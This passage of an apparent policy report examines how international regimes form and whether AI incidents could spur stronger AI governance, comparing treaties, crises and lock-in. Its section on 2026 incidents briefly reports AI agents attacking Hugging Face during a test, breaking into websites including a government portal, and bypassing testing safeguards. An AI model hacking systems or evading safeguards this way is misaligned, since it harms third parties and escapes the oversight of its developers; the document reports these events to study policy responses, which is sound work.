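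Preparation for the Chemical Weapons Convention looks most like a series of stages. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed countries to own them. So many governments reserved the right to retaliate that the protocol became little more than a promise not to use the weapons first. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, an American–Soviet working group later developed ideas that became part of the convention, including routine and challenge inspections.

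Governments then tried the inspections out. In June 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Britain was running trial challenge inspections at its own military sites (Hansard 1989). West Germany, Yugoslavia and New Zealand were among the other countries that reported on trials. In the early British exercises, inspectors became more suspicious when they had to argue for each small step of access, especially when they finally got into a building and found it empty, according to the Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin.

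Britain's solution was to let inspectors randomly choose some of the places they entered. If 10 of a site's 100 rooms contain something forbidden, inspectors who choose 20 rooms at random have about a 90 percent chance of entering at least one of the 10, and the government keeps the other 80 rooms private. The same method could work for halls in a data centre.

Negotiations also showed what inspections governments would accept on their own territory. In 1984 the United States proposed challenge inspections that no government could refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in August 1987. The United States and its allies later softened the proposal, and according to the U.S. Army, their revision would have let a challenged state delay inspectors and bargain over what they saw. Also in August 1987, the United States dropped its demand in the INF talks for inspections of any suspicious site.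 A government may find it easy to propose strict AI inspections when it expects its rival to refuse, so the proposal alone is weak evidence that it would open its own data centres.

### Ten regimes under the test

The table applies the test to ten well-documented regimes, most of which appear often in plans for AI. For the regimes that pass, the last column lists earlier agreements on roughly the same problem.

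| Regime and first year | Powers at birth | Main powers added later | Fully formed? | Earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund, 1947 | Approve large exchange-rate changes, lend, cut off borrowers | Broader oversight of exchange-rate policies (1978) | Yes, narrowly | Currency agreement between the United States, Britain and France, 1936 |
| Civil aviation (ICAO), 1947 | Set standards | Compulsory audits (1999) | No | |
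| European Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | Make binding decisions, fine companies, settle disputes in court | Wider economic powers through a new treaty (1958) | Yes | International Authority for the Ruhr, 1949 |
| IAEA, 1957 | Inspect where a government agrees | Check all declared material in most countries (1970s) | No | |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Hear complaints through the UN Security Council | None | No | |
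| Ozone convention, 1988 | Coordinate research | Binding cuts (1989) | No | |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Inspect listed missile sites | None | Yes | None |
| Climate convention, 1994 | Require emissions reports | Binding limits for some countries (2005) | No | |
| World Trade Organization, 1995 | Issue binding rulings on trade disputes | None | Yes | GATT, 1947 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Make routine and challenge inspections | Identify those responsible for attacks (2018) | Yes | Geneva Protocol, 1925 |

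Five of the ten regimes pass the test. How many of those five skipped the early stages depends on what counts as a stage. Abbott and Snidal describe the usual stages as non-binding declarations, vague undertakings and agreements among a few states. If an earlier agreement of this kind disqualifies a regime, only the INF Treaty is left, or two regimes if the loose currency agreement of 1936 doesn't count. If negotiations, trial inspections and agreements on related subjects also count as stages, none of the five is left.

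Under the broadest definition, every regime grows in stages, because every treaty needs negotiation. The claim that regimes grow in stages would then be no use to anyone deciding what to build. The narrower definition is more informative, but most of the earlier agreements it counts were still unlike the first stages proposed for AI. The Geneva Protocol had no organisation and took effect almost seventy years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Only GATT gave governments decades of practice in a weaker institution before they created a stronger one.

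Preparation can test methods and build confidence, two of the things planners expect from early institutions. It also avoids the risk that a weak institution becomes permanent. But a treaty protects nobody while governments are still drafting it. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran for much of the 1980s, while negotiators in Geneva were working on the ban on them.

The figure of five in ten is not an estimate of how often strong starts succeed, because the table includes only well-known regimes that came into existence. It omits plans such as the International Trade Organization, whose charter more than fifty governments signed in 1948. The US Congress never approved the charter, and the organization never opened. The table also omits weak institutions that closed or were forgotten.

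Suppose governments tried to found fifty strong regimes and only five survived the negotiations, while five of twenty weak ones later became strong. The weak start would have succeeded 25 percent of the time and the strong start 10 percent. But a researcher who surveyed only today's strong regimes would find five from each route and might conclude that both work equally well.

### Conditions behind the sudden starts

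The same problem affects any list of what the successful cases have in common. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) discuss their own case studies and warn that a factor can look sufficient because researchers studied cases where it coincided with the result. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed despite a dominant sponsor, a recent war and months of expert preparation.

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan's terms, but in the three successful cases the most powerful governments could accept what they were giving up. The superpowers kept thousands of longer-range nuclear weapons after destroying their INF missiles. In 1990 they agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks, two years before negotiators finished the global ban. The United States had largely written the Fund's rules and expected to benefit from them. This condition is the hardest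 to meet for AI because neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it can do without its best models.

Only a few governments had to agree on the central bargain. Two negotiated the INF Treaty, and two worked out most of the terms of the International Monetary Fund. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed many more, but it would have achieved much less without the two countries with the largest stockpiles. For AI, the United States and China could probably settle the main terms before inviting others, as the Americans and British did before Bretton Woods. Other countries might resent this, but some could join because they wanted what the two offered.

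The strong powers also had limits that made them easier to accept. INF inspectors could go only to listed sites, governments could shield equipment during a challenge inspection, and most of the Fund's members could postpone free exchange of their currencies. An AI treaty that gave inspectors unlimited access from the first day would go further than any of these regimes did.

It also helped when inspectors had something definite to check, such as missiles, which they could count and measure. Chemicals are harder to check because many have both civilian and military uses, so the OPCW relies more on spot checks and judgments of risk, as Trapp explains. AI is probably in between, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check what the chips are computing.

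Finally, both arms treaties had practice inspections before the real ones began. Britain tested challenge inspections at its own military bases years before any treaty required them. Governments can now do the same for AI without waiting for a political breakthrough, for example by inviting a practice team into one of their own data centres.

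## Crises as triggers, and the idea of an AI warning shot

Practice inspections can prepare governments for a political breakthrough, but they can't trigger one. Many people who want strong AI institutions expect an accident to do that. They call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an AI incident serious enough to alarm governments but not so serious that it is too late to act.

The warning shot hypothesis is that if an AI system does visible harm, and governments can trace the harm to it, they will soon accept an institution that they had refused and would otherwise have kept refusing. If a government responds by signing a declaration it already liked, or by joining a new forum without powers, that doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

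### From shock to institution

Suppose an AI agent disables payment systems in six countries for three days. Four things have to happen before this crisis can produce an institution. Heads of government have to give the problem their attention, because officials can't offer concessions without their backing. They have to agree roughly on what went wrong. Somebody needs to have a plan ready, since attention usually fades before lawyers can draft a treaty from scratch. And the countries that matter need a forum where they can adopt the plan.

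If these four conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance, all four would occur only 24 percent of the time. In practice they are linked, since a worse accident gets more attention and makes it easier to convene a forum. Governments can prepare only the plan and the forum in advance. If they made sure of both, the chance of all four in this example would rise to 49 percent.

### Four crises that led to agreements

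The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912 with lifeboat places for about 1,180 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. The radio operator on a nearby ship had gone to bed. It was easy to see that ships needed lifeboat places for everyone and a radio operator on watch at night. A radio conference already scheduled for that June in London adopted new rules on radio watches within three months of the sinking. In January 1914, thirteen countries signed a convention on safety at sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and set up a shared patrol to look for icebergs, but governments mostly inspected their own ships. War broke out before the convention could take effect. Several countries applied parts of it anyway, but a full replacement came into force only in 1933.

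India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London the next year and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on a common code for nuclear exports by early 1976 and published guidelines in January 1978. The guidelines are not legally binding, and at first they let members sell to a country that kept some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors. The group then held no full meeting until 1991. It barred such sales in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, but exempted India from that rule in 2008.

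The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. By 26 September governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one on emergency assistance. Experts negotiated the texts in only about four weeks because the IAEA had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

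Those guidelines were partly a response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. That accident fits the definition of a warning shot better than Chernobyl does, since it alarmed governments but did little or no measurable harm to health. Yet it led only to voluntary guidance on notice and assistance, and governments did not agree to binding rules until after Chernobyl.

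In September 2008 the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and credit markets around the world froze. The following April, G20 leaders agreed to create the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the financial system and coordinates national regulators. They built it out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis, and added countries such as China, India and Brazil. Members review each other's rules, but the board's decisions don't bind them. Microsoft says AI governance also needs to manage emerging risks to global stability, as the board does.

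| Crisis | What governments already had | What they agreed | Time taken | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | National safety laws and a scheduled radio conference | Convention on safety at sea | 21 months | Governments mostly inspected their own ships |
| India's nuclear test, 1974 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and a committee of some suppliers | Common code for nuclear exports | 20 months, and two more years to publish guidelines | Not legally binding |
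| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA guidelines on notice and assistance | Two conventions | 5 months | No inspection of reactors |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Financial Stability Forum | Financial Stability Board | Under 7 months | Decisions not binding |

The two fastest results came where governments could reuse an existing text or enlarge an existing body. But none of the four agreements gave international inspectors the right to enter a site against a government's wishes. The closest case is the stronger nuclear inspections that followed the 1991 discoveries in Iraq, but governments took nearly six years to agree on them, and they are still voluntary. These crises are therefore good evidence that a shock can speed up an agreement, but they provide little evidence that it will lead governments to accept intrusive inspection.

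Well-known crises make the link between crises and international agreements look stronger than it is, because people remember these crises partly for the agreements that followed. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but the International Labour Organization didn't adopt a convention on major industrial accidents until 1993, and few countries have joined it.

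### Covid-19 and the pandemic agreement

Covid-19 shows that a larger disaster does not necessarily produce a stronger institution. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but its members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until 20 May 2025. The agreement expressly gives WHO's staff no authority to order lockdowns or change national laws. The most contested subject was how countries share samples of dangerous viruses and what they get in return. Negotiators left it to an annex, which governments must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. The United States, which had announced that it was leaving WHO, took no part in the final talks.

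Governments were paying attention and had a forum with nearly universal membership, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. American and Chinese officials blamed each other for the outbreak, poorer countries blamed richer ones for hoarding vaccines, and many voters thought the restrictions had done more harm than the virus. Governments also had no agreed draft. WHO members decided to negotiate only in December 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic, by which time many politicians wanted to move on to other issues.

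AI resembles the pandemic more than the Titanic in that the two leading AI powers distrust each other, many poorer countries care most about getting access, and the information a treaty would have to cover is valuable to whoever holds it.

### The incidents of 2026

Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days in July, and that nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since disclosed other hacking incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

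These incidents come close to what the hypothesis requires. They were public, the companies admitted their systems were responsible, and the damage was limited. They have also had several months to produce results.

The clearest result is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators, and it asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI reaches capability thresholds.

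Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed the call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), though many newspapers reported 22 countries. The number of countries reached 26 within days (Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026)), and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put it at 32 in November, plus the European Commission. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds.

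Two days after the launch, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. A briefing does not commit the Council to any action. It can bind every UN member, but the United States and China each have a veto.

On 25 and 26 September, Washington and Beijing announced their AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other in almost identical statements (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The voluntary White House accord with leading American companies followed three days later. The companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the accord doesn't require them to report anything to regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

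### Progress since September

At the AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked for a common framework "within the next year" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). In other remarks that day, his request was only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would not be a treaty or a regulation (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

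Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the hosts' closing statement as a political appeal without firm financial commitments and found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the deadline.

French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. If a large market adopted that idea, it would put more pressure on developers than anything else governments have proposed since July. Access to American airports created pressure in aviation for much the same reason.

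Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but no public account of its results seems to have appeared.

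The incident channel is still mostly an idea. In mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). More basically, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American companies to tell their own government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies. An official using the hotline might therefore not know what had happened.

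### What the incidents caused

Some of this activity would have happened anyway, since the General Assembly had already set up its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. Gill says that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017, but nine years of progress in AI would explain much of that increase. A comparison with 2025 would better show the effect of the incidents.

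The evidence for a causal link is strongest for the Call for Control. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) opens by referring to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards. The call's initiators also cited the Hugging Face attack to argue that the matter was urgent (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). Støre gave a slightly different reason, telling the Norwegian outlet VG that he was responding to the worries of people at AI companies (Anews). Both reasons could be true, since the incidents gave those people a recent example to point to.

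However, the institution the signatories want to explore is an old idea. Guterres had already backed an agency modelled on the IAEA in 2023. The incidents probably do more to explain why twenty governments endorsed it in September 2026 than what it would do. Incident reporting, by contrast, responds directly to the summer's events. It appears in the Call for Control, Guterres's requests at Bridgetown and the American–Chinese channel.

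That channel has another possible cause. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board it when a senior analyst rejected the report. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Chinese and American officials met in New York and discussed AI. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) suggests that the near miss led to the channel, but acknowledges that neither government has connected the two.

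The timing is suggestive, but officials had other reasons to talk. The meeting was the eighth round of an existing series of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)), and the leaders' summit was already approaching. The two governments had also held a similar dialogue before, when officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 talks look partly like a return to that earlier effort.

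The White House accord is harder to judge. In mid-September Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" (AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)), and less than two weeks later he was asking companies to sign a safety agreement. The incidents plausibly contributed to this shift. But companies largely supervise themselves under the accord, so it doesn't show that governments will now accept measures they used to refuse.

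So far, the response in 2026 looks more like the one to Three Mile Island than the one to Chernobyl. Governments have promised to talk, report and consider, but none of the responses gives anyone the power to inspect a frontier developer. It is too early to call this a failure, since the conference that followed the sinking of the Titanic opened nineteen months later. But negotiators finished drafting both conventions within four months of Chernobyl, whereas no formal negotiations on binding rules for frontier AI had begun four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

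In September, a reporter asked Guterres why he didn't use that month's meeting of world leaders for a summit on AI, and he replied that there wasn't time to prepare one properly. Using the UN, the obvious forum, is also politically difficult. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that people wouldn't reject the idea just because of the UN's role. Støre said he would be glad to see the G7 or G20 take it up. Their flexibility is sensible, given how the United States regards the UN, but it means that nobody yet knows where a government should send a draft treaty.

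### Ambiguous warnings

The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, so people can draw different lessons from it. It may show that developers are losing control of their agents, which would be a reason for international limits. Or it may show that one company built a poor test environment, which that company can fix. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He says a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions.

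Spielkamp is right that governments with jurisdiction over these companies don't need a treaty to punish them. His remedy is less useful to countries without jurisdiction. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked at Bridgetown whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. She thinks it should, but she would need an American court or an international agreement to make it pay.

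Ambiguity is more dangerous between rivals. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would struggle to tell this from an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A warning shot could then set off a crisis between the two states whose agreement matters most.

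Governments may be able to agree on reporting AI incidents without first settling why they happen, as they did with nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. Experts disagreed for years about what had caused the explosion. The Soviet account in 1986 mainly blamed the operators, while international experts in 1992 put much more weight on the reactor's design. But everyone could see that the Soviet Union should have warned its neighbours, and the notification convention required only that countries give such warnings.

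The United States and China would still have to define an AI incident, which is harder than defining a missile launch was. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether the channel between them would cover a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. According to Huxiu, the two sides also disagree about who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, and China doesn't want the United States to set the definition alone.

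### Warnings that become routine or come too late

People can get used to accidents that happen often. Huxiu cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 1,664 incidents of AI escaping control by August 2026. The count includes 306 in July, or about ten a day. Most must have been minor. If governments keep hearing of such incidents and nothing terrible follows, they may conclude that the problem is tolerable.

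Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, fears this pattern in military AI. He told VOA that fatal mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to work out now how an AI error could start or widen a war.

As governments grow used to AI incidents, it also becomes more likely that the first one to prompt action will be too severe to recover from. Suppose that incidents become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in harm. If governments act on any incident above a certain level of harm, and recovery becomes impossible at a hundred times that level, then 4 percent of the incidents that prompt action will be too severe to recover from. If governments come to act only on incidents ten times worse than before, the figure rises to 20 percent. The real numbers are unknown, but any plan that relies on a large shock needs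 one severe enough to prompt action and mild enough to recover from, and the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

A series of smaller incidents could also build support gradually, if each one brought in a few more governments. The growing list of signatories to the Call for Control fits this pattern better than that of a single decisive shock. But neither the United States nor China has signed, and Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

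Governments can draft agreements before the next serious AI incident happens. The easiest step would be to publish guidelines on which AI incidents a government should report, to whom and within how many hours, as the IAEA did for nuclear incidents after Three Mile Island. Most governments would probably accept voluntary guidelines, and after a later crisis they could make them binding within months. Inspection would need a separate draft, for which a few governments would have to settle the hardest questions in advance, including which sites inspectors could enter and what the owners could keep hidden.

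## How weak first institutions can block stronger ones

Staged plans assume that each institution makes the next one easier to build, but a weak first institution could make it harder. For example, voluntary guidelines on reporting AI incidents might help governments agree on binding rules after a later crisis, but they might also let governments claim that they had already dealt with the problem.

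### Lock-in and crowding out

Lock-in occurs when an early institutional choice persists because it has become hard to change. The founding rules may let any member veto a change. Staff may resist a reform that threatens their jobs, and governments that have written an agreement into national law may not want to reopen it in parliament.

Crowding out happens when a weak institution uses up the attention, money or political demand that a stronger one would need. Voters who hear that the UN has a body for AI may stop asking for a stronger one. A small country's foreign ministry may have only two officials who work on AI, and if both spend the year preparing for annual dialogues, neither has time to negotiate a treaty.

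The two mechanisms predict different things, so evidence can help to tell them apart.

| | Lock-in | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for a stronger institution | Stays high, but proposals fail | Falls after the weak one opens |
| What opponents of change do | Use their votes and the rules | Point to the weak institution as sufficient |
| What happens if someone opens a new forum with easier rules | Willing states move there and make progress | Few governments take an interest |

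It's also possible that the weak institution makes no difference. Governments that don't want strong rules tend to create weak institutions and then refuse to strengthen them, but they might have rejected strong rules just as firmly without one. A good check is whether they were already rejecting such rules before the institution existed.

### The UN Forum on Forests

Governments sometimes create an institution that they don't intend to use. Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, describes how governments repeatedly failed to negotiate a policy agreement on deforestation, then created the United Nations Forum on Forests. He calls it a "hollow entity" because they deliberately gave it no power to make decisions. He attributes its creation partly to a norm that states should tackle environmental problems together, which makes having no institution embarrassing.

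The forum's early record fits his description. It inherited proposals for sustainable forestry that had taken five years to negotiate, but by 2004 most countries had not decided whether to carry them out, according to Down To Earth's *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*. Governments held a session in May 2005 to strengthen the arrangement but couldn't agree how, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They provisionally accepted four global goals, including reversing the loss of forest cover. They promised only to discuss the scope of a voluntary code later and set no date for doing so, according to the Congo Basin Forest Partnership (CBFP, 2025).

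In a 2021 Ecopolitics Podcast interview, *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics*, Dimitrov said that states use weak institutions like the UN Forum on Forests as an excuse to say, "We don't need anything else," which is how a weak institution crowds out a stronger one. But governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992, eight years before the forum existed, so the forum can't explain their original refusal. Some countries also kept seeking action elsewhere after it was created. In late 2005, Papua New Guinea and Costa Rica took deforestation to the UN climate talks, which eventually produced a system of payments for countries that protect their forests.

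Dimitrov gives the Copenhagen Accord, the non-binding climate deal of 2009, as another example. Governments concluded the Paris Agreement six years later, so any excuse the accord gave them didn't last long. The agreement did keep the accord's system of voluntary national targets, which might be a sign of lock-in, although many governments would have opposed binding targets anyway. Dimitrov makes a good case that governments create empty institutions on purpose, but the evidence that these institutions then prevent stronger ones is weaker.

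### The Biological Weapons Convention

Until the late 1960s, diplomats usually discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed separating them in 1968, partly because a ban on biological weapons looked easier to agree on. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without inspections, and it still has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993, but it had strong inspections from the start.

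This looks like crowding out, with serious consequences. The Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention. However, biological weapons are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. A country can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample in equipment that also makes vaccines, whereas a militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes up a lot of space. If governments had insisted on inspectors in 1972, they might have had no biological treaty.

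Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a compliance protocol in 1995. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the chairman's draft of April 2001 would have required countries to declare their most relevant facilities. Inspectors would have made random visits to check the declarations and could have investigated alleged violations.

The United States rejected the draft that July. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, report that it was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol, and that most others were unwilling to continue without the United States. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that inspectors would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a guilty country's sites, and that the protocol could therefore "misdirect world attention". So he feared that weak inspections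 would crowd out better measures. He may have been right about the inspections, but he offered little to replace them beyond export controls, codes of ethics and better responses to disease outbreaks.

In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. The Arms Control Association says no other country favoured ending the mandate. According to the Acronym Institute, the dispute led governments to suspend the whole review conference. When the conference resumed in 2002, governments settled for the annual meetings, and they didn't formally return to verification for twenty years.

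This case only partly fits the lock-in account. Demand for inspections was high in 2001, as the account predicts, but the convention's own rules were not the main obstacle. A majority of members can bring an amendment into force for the countries that accept it, so the others could have gone ahead without the United States. They chose not to, probably because they saw little value in an inspection system that left it out. The convention also had hardly any staff who might have resisted change to protect their jobs.

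American politics probably mattered more to the protocol's fate than the design of the 1972 convention. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons for President Clinton, said his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. If so, its fate depended heavily on the close presidential election of 2000. Some other governments, however, were making demands that could have made the talks fail anyway. Discussions continue. In November 2026, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued that new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and risks from AI.

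### Autonomous weapons and land mines

Lock-in is easier to see in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The following month, the convention's review conference agreed only to spend two more years developing one, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). As expected under lock-in, demand for an instrument remained high while the consensus rule let a minority hold back progress.

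States have bypassed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before. In 1996 its members agreed to restrict land mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a complete ban in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008.

These cases suggest that a veto in one institution is less of an obstacle when willing states can leave and still achieve something. Those states could destroy their own mines whatever Russia or China did. A new forum would help much less with AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers. But the option of leaving can still put pressure on a reluctant government, and it reduces the time lost waiting for the slowest state, which was Downs's main concern.

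### How GATT became the WTO

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the best example of a weak first institution that gave way to a stronger one. Twenty-three countries signed it in 1947 as a temporary arrangement until the planned International Trade Organization (ITO) opened. The ITO never opened, and members applied GATT "provisionally" for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. During that time, members could keep many existing laws that conflicted with GATT, and its secretariat was formally the commission set up to prepare for the ITO.

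But GATT was strong in one important respect, because its members made specific promises to cut tariffs. Average tariffs on industrial goods in rich countries fell from roughly 20 percent or more to about 5 percent, and exporters gained from each round of cuts. Companies that had built factories to serve foreign customers had a reason to want better enforcement. The Forum on Forests had no comparable group of businesses with money at stake.

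By the 1980s, GATT members wanted rules on services, patents and farming as well as tariffs. Downs cites the WTO as an example of states strengthening enforcement as their cooperation deepens. A formal enforcement system gives members a common judgment on whether a member has broken a rule and how large the penalty should be. Without one, each government has to decide for itself, and its companies may doubt that rivals abroad are following the rules.

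GATT's rules could still have held up the change, because some amendments needed every member's consent. The United States and the European Community got around this by putting the new agreements into a single package under a new organisation. They then left the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost its treaty right to their tariff cuts. The United States was also already punishing trading partners, which made an international tribunal more attractive.

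The WTO replaced GATT mainly because powerful members wanted more than GATT could provide and were willing to leave it. This supports starting with weak enforcement if the commitments have real content, but it gives less support to starting with a forum that has no commitments. Replacing GATT also required the two largest markets to act together. The WTO now has its own lock-in problem, because its consensus rule lets the United States block the appointment of appeal judges.

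### What low-cost institutions do well

The networks and informal groups that governments increasingly prefer are less prone to lock-in. Abbott and Faude (2021), in *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*, use the term "low-cost institutions" for informal intergovernmental organisations, networks of officials and partnerships with private groups. These are easier to create, run, change and leave than treaty organisations, and they let governments keep more control. Officials often like them because setting one up doesn't require parliament to ratify a treaty.

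Abbott and Faude argue that such institutions can achieve modest cooperation when political divisions rule out a treaty. They can share information, develop guidelines, try out methods and complement a treaty organisation, but they are poorly suited to making and enforcing binding commitments. Abbott and Faude also warn that the spread of these institutions complicates governance and draws attention away from existing institutions.

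Governments can easily change or abandon an informal network, so it is unlikely to lock them in. Informality does less to prevent crowding out, because such networks are so easy to create that governments may set up several and use them as evidence of progress. The network of AI safety institutes changed its name and appointed a coordinator without amending a treaty. Its members could easily give it a new task in the same way, but crowding out could leave them with little motivation to do so.

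### Centralising AI governance early or late

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare a single international organisation for AI with a patchwork of smaller bodies. A central organisation could have more political influence, avoid duplication and spare small countries from attending many meetings. It could also be slow and brittle, and might have to weaken its rules to attract members. They think a well-designed organisation covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation.

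Waiting also has risks. While institutions remain fragmented, a government can take its case to whichever body is most sympathetic, and several bodies may set incompatible standards. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected fragmentation to last for some time and recommended monitoring whether the institutions began to organise themselves. One sign might be that the UN panel relied on the safety institutes' tests and a regulator acted on the panel's findings.

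Accascina fears that arrangements AI companies and their host governments make outside any international institution, weak or strong, will become permanent. He expects later decision-makers to extend these arrangements because that will be easier than building a multilateral alternative. His example is Anthropic's most capable model, which a US export-control order took offline for everyone in mid-2026. Two weeks later, the US government let about a hundred American institutions use it again. Other countries had no part in either decision, although the model affected them.

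Accascina is right to worry about who makes these decisions, but his example is not strong evidence of lock-in. The US government changed its policy within two weeks, and in September it interrupted the British institute's access to new models for seventeen days. The arrangements seem easy to change, but American control over them may be harder to change, because the US government would have to give up power that it now uses often. Accascina also says that the years from 1953 to 1957 fixed the nuclear system for the next seventy years. But governments changed nuclear safeguards a great deal in 1971 and 1997, though the special treatment of the nuclear powers survived both reforms.

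China has started an alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish it. China first proposed the organization in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, and the published summaries mention no inspections or limits on developers.

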